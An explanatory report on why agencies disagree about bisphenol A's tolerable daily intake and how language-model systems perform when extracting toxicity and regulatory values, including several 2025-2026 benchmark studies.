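Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in some hard plastics and in the resins that line food cans. In 2015, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary tolerable daily intake (TDI) of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) replaced it with 0.2 nanograms (ng) per kilogram, which is 20,000 times lower. On the same day, 19 April 2023, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) set a TDI of 200 ng per kilogram in its own opinion, *Bisphenol A* (2023). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also rejected EFSA's new value.

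Older figures remain in circulation. BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) lists a TDI of 50 µg from before 2015. An older version of BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* gives the 0.04 ng that EFSA proposed in a draft in December 2021. A system that searched for BPA's tolerable intake could therefore find all of these:

| Source of the value | ng/kg a day | Status |
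|---|---|---|
| EFSA, before 2015 | 50,000 | Superseded |
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 | Superseded |
| EFSA draft, December 2021 | 0.04 | Superseded by the final opinion |
| EFSA, April 2023 | 0.2 | Disputed by BfR and EMA |
| BfR, April 2023 | 200 | In conflict with EFSA's value |
| EMA, in its joint report with EFSA | None | Disagrees with EFSA's value |

Simple rules for choosing a source do badly here. A rule that takes the lowest value returns the one from the abandoned draft. A rule that takes the newest value excludes EFSA's older figures but can't choose between two opinions published on the same day. The BfR opinion also gives its value in micrograms, as 0.2 µg, so a system that drops the units could read both the EFSA and BfR limits as 0.2 and miss the conflict, although the limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

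The choice of limit determines whether ordinary exposure looks safe. BfR cites an estimate that adults took in about 200 to 1,100 ng/kg a day in 2015 from food and thermal paper, such as till receipts. That intake is well below EFSA's 2015 limit, but it is 1 to 5.5 times BfR's limit and 1,000 to 5,500 times EFSA's 2023 limit.

#### Where the 0.2 came from

EFSA started from an experiment in which mice received BPA during pregnancy and nursing. Their offspring had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation, in the spleen. According to the full version of *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, EFSA divided its starting dose by 50, which implies that the starting dose was about 10 ng/kg.

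The usual factor of 10 between animals and people is the product of 4, for differences in how the body absorbs and removes a chemical, and 2.5, for differences in how tissues respond to it. For BPA, EFSA replaced the 4 with a BPA-specific conversion from the mouse dose to an equivalent human dose. It kept the standard 2.5 and the standard 10 for differences between people, and included another factor of 2 for the remaining uncertainty, giving a combined factor of 50.

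A factor of 50 can account for at most 50-fold of the 20,000-fold drop. The other 400-fold or more must come from the starting dose, so the dispute is mainly about whether that dose should have been based on the change in immune cells.

#### Differences of data and of method

EFSA and EMA (2023) set out their disagreement in a joint report. EMA accepts that Th17 cells increased in the mice but disputes that this increase shows harm to people.

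The agencies distinguish between a disease, such as asthma, and an intermediate effect, a measurable change that may lead to one. Both may accept intermediate effects as evidence, but EMA wants direct evidence from the studies themselves that the change is a step towards the disease before it will base a limit on that change. EFSA will infer the link from the evidence as a whole, even if no single study demonstrates it. It points to research connecting Th17 cells with psoriasis, asthma and other inflammatory diseases, but agrees there is no direct causal link with the type of allergy EMA discusses.

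They had a similar dispute over a study in which BPA reduced the number of ovarian follicles in mice. EFSA considered the reduction consistent with early reproductive ageing. EMA replied that the researchers had reported only ratios, not individual counts, and that the finding didn't establish reduced fertility even in mice.

BfR also considers the Th17 increase unsuitable for predicting harm in people. It based its own limit on reduced sperm counts in adult rats. Unlike EMA, it also objects that EFSA evaluated, with few exceptions, only studies published from 2013 to 2018.

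| Point | What the agencies say | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Did Th17 cells increase in mice? | EFSA and EMA agree that they did | None |
| Does the increase count as harm? | EFSA says yes; EMA and BfR find the evidence insufficient | Method: what counts as harm and as proof of cause |
| Which years of research count? | EFSA's main search ran from January 2013 to October 2018; BfR wanted a wider range | Data |
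| Which kinds of study can set a limit? | EMA relies on standardised studies for its main evidence; EFSA also gives weight to academic experiments | Method, which leads to different data |
| Do other studies contradict the Th17 finding? | EMA cites a large US programme that found no immune damage at low doses; EFSA replies that it did not measure Th17 cells in mice | Data, because the measurement is missing |

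The last row is a good test of an extraction system. For the US programme, the correct entry under "Th17 cells in mice" is "not measured". If a system reads "no evidence of immune damage" and enters "no change", it creates a false contradiction between two studies that measured different things.

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is harder to extract because regulators can disagree about which effects are adverse. If a dose raises Th17 cells and does nothing else, EFSA considers that effect adverse, but EMA may not. A system should therefore record the dose, the measured change and who judged it harmful, so that a regulator with a different definition of "adverse" can reuse the entry.

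EFSA and EMA concluded that they could not agree on a TDI because they use different methods and definitions for different purposes. EMA weighs the risks of medicines, which may contain traces of BPA from packaging, while EFSA protects people who are exposed to BPA in food all their lives. Rereading the mouse study can't settle the disagreement, because a toxicologist who checked every number would confirm both agencies' figures.

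EU law already requires something close to separate reporting when the two agencies can't resolve a scientific disagreement. They must give the European Commission a public joint document that explains the disputed issues and the uncertainties in the data. The Commission and member states then decide how much BPA may pass from packaging into food.

### How agencies weigh conflicting and indirect studies

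Assessors following EFSA's general guidance on weight of evidence gather the evidence, weigh each piece for reliability and relevance, and combine it, taking account of how consistent the results are. Under EFSA's guidance on uncertainty, they also list what could make the conclusion wrong and, where possible, express their overall uncertainty as a probability. For BPA, EFSA asked experts to estimate the probability that the Th17 change was linked to disease. A reader can see where the experts' judgement entered the result, which wasn't reached by counting the studies on each side.

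The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses the hazards of individual chemicals through its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). Under the IRIS handbook, assessors judge the human and animal evidence separately before combining the two, and use research on biological mechanisms to help explain the results. They generally presume that harm in animals is relevant to people unless there is good evidence that it isn't.

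This presumption matters for language models. Under GRADE, reviewers may lower their rating when the evidence is indirect. If a model did the same for chemicals and answered "insufficient data" whenever there were no human studies, regulators would have no answer for many substances. The model would make the opposite error if it treated every change in a mouse as a sign of human disease.

EFSA and EMA report that a specific factor may be appropriate when moving from an intermediate effect in animals to a disease in people. EFSA didn't quantify one for BPA because it lacked the data and specific guidance. A system that supplied a plausible factor would be inventing a part of the assessment that EFSA deliberately left out.

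### Tests of models on chemical documents

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026) tested four models on safety data sheets, the documents that suppliers provide with hazardous chemicals. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved the highest accuracy, 84%. Depending on the model and prompt, the models filled in 11% to 28% of the fields that had no value in the sheet and missed 14% to 25% of the values that were there.

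The prompt told models to enter "null" if information was "explicitly missing", but it may not have made clear what to enter when a sheet didn't mention the information. In a printed example for sulphuric acid, the treatment entry is "none". A reader can't tell whether the sheet recommends no treatment or doesn't mention any, and the difference could matter in an emergency.

The test was smaller than the paper's figure of more than 50,000 extracted fields suggests. It used only ten sheets with 235 fields each, or 2,350 distinct fields. Running these through 21 combinations of model, prompt and file format gives 49,350 extractions. The models are also several generations old.

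*RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction from US state rules on PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment. Two specialists annotated 488 fields in 20 documents and marked the passage that supported each value. With several examples in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.74 for the values within regulations and 0.64 for the supporting passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages exclude three documents where the model returned unusable output. Counting them as zero would lower the values score to about 0.63.

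Some errors looked like real numbers placed in the wrong field. A document's own date often had no label, and models chose a later date that followed words such as "Approved on". Strict scoring also penalised harmless differences, such as "rug" for "rugs".

For two fields, including whether a manufacturer had added PFAS intentionally, the form required "false" instead of an abstention when the document didn't mention the subject. A system that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same answer for a rule that excludes intentional use and one that doesn't discuss it. *RegExtract* also left out rules on contamination limits, so its scores don't measure how well models extract safe doses.

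#### Toxicity values from the literature

*Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system that searched 22.5 million biomedical papers. About 91,000 of its records cover lethal doses, mostly the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. Each record includes a supporting passage and details such as how the animals received the chemical.

The researchers compared Starling's records with existing benchmarks that give each molecule a single label. For 24.6% of the molecules in a benchmark on crossing the blood-brain barrier, most of Starling's extractions contradicted the label. This isn't an error rate for either side. To find out who was right, people read the supporting documents for disputed molecules with at least three extractions:

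| Property | Molecules reviewed | Benchmark wrong | Starling wrong | Literature ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the blood-brain barrier | 138 | 98 | 10 | 30 |
| LD50 | 95 | 37 | 10 | 48 |

Many of the benchmark's errors about which chemicals enter the brain were clear-cut. For example, it listed levodopa as unable to enter the brain, although the drug treats Parkinson's disease by doing so. But about half of the disputed LD50 values had no clear right answer, compared with 22% of the disputed brain labels, so recording a single LD50 per chemical would hide ambiguity more often than recording a single brain label.

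Many of these apparent conflicts arise because studies gave the chemical by different routes, and an injected dose can be far more toxic than a swallowed one. Jones and colleagues calculate that route accounted for 56% of the variation in a molecule's LD50 values, on average. This figure is probably too high because they included molecules with only two values. If those values came from different routes, the calculation attributes all of the variation to route, even when the difference is due to chance. A record of a lethal dose is still incomplete without the route.

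An LD50 is also easier to extract than a NOAEL, because it is based on deaths and doesn't require a judgment about which effects are harmful. None of these tests has separate results for NOAELs or LOAELs. A team could measure the most obvious risk by including studies like study B and counting how often a system enters a NOAEL that the study never established.

Starling takes the claims in papers at face value and doesn't weigh one source against another. It could correctly extract the increase in Th17 cells from the BPA literature, but deciding whether to base a limit on that finding would be a separate task.

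#### A system that reverses uncertain claims

*Decoding Plastic Toxicity* (Jana, Sinha and Dasgupta, 2025) describes a system that resolves conflicting evidence about whether plastic pollutants cause disease. The system used a small Llama model to extract links between pollutants and diseases from 5,282 abstracts. When sources disagreed, the model scored each passage for reliability, date and relevance. The system then subtracted the total score of the opposing passages from that of the supporting ones and divided the result by the total for all passages. If the final value was at least 0.8, the system accepted the link. Otherwise, it recorded that the pollutant does not cause the disease.

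This rule has no option for reporting uncertainty. If every passage either supports or contradicts a link, the rule accepts the link only when it has 90% of the weighted evidence. It would report a link with 85% support as no link.

The link between microplastics and disturbed gut bacteria scored 0.45. The model's explanation was that the evidence came mainly from animal studies, with very few in humans. Under the rule, the system records that microplastics do not cause the disturbance, although "uncertain in humans" would have been a reasonable entry. The link between BPA and infertility in women scored 0.81, so the system accepted it, even though, according to its explanation, researchers were still investigating whether BPA directly causes infertility in people.

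Specialists checked 100 of the links that scored at least 0.8 and judged 92 correct. Jana and colleagues do not report a similar check of the links the system had reversed, where it could have treated a lack of human studies as a finding of no harm.
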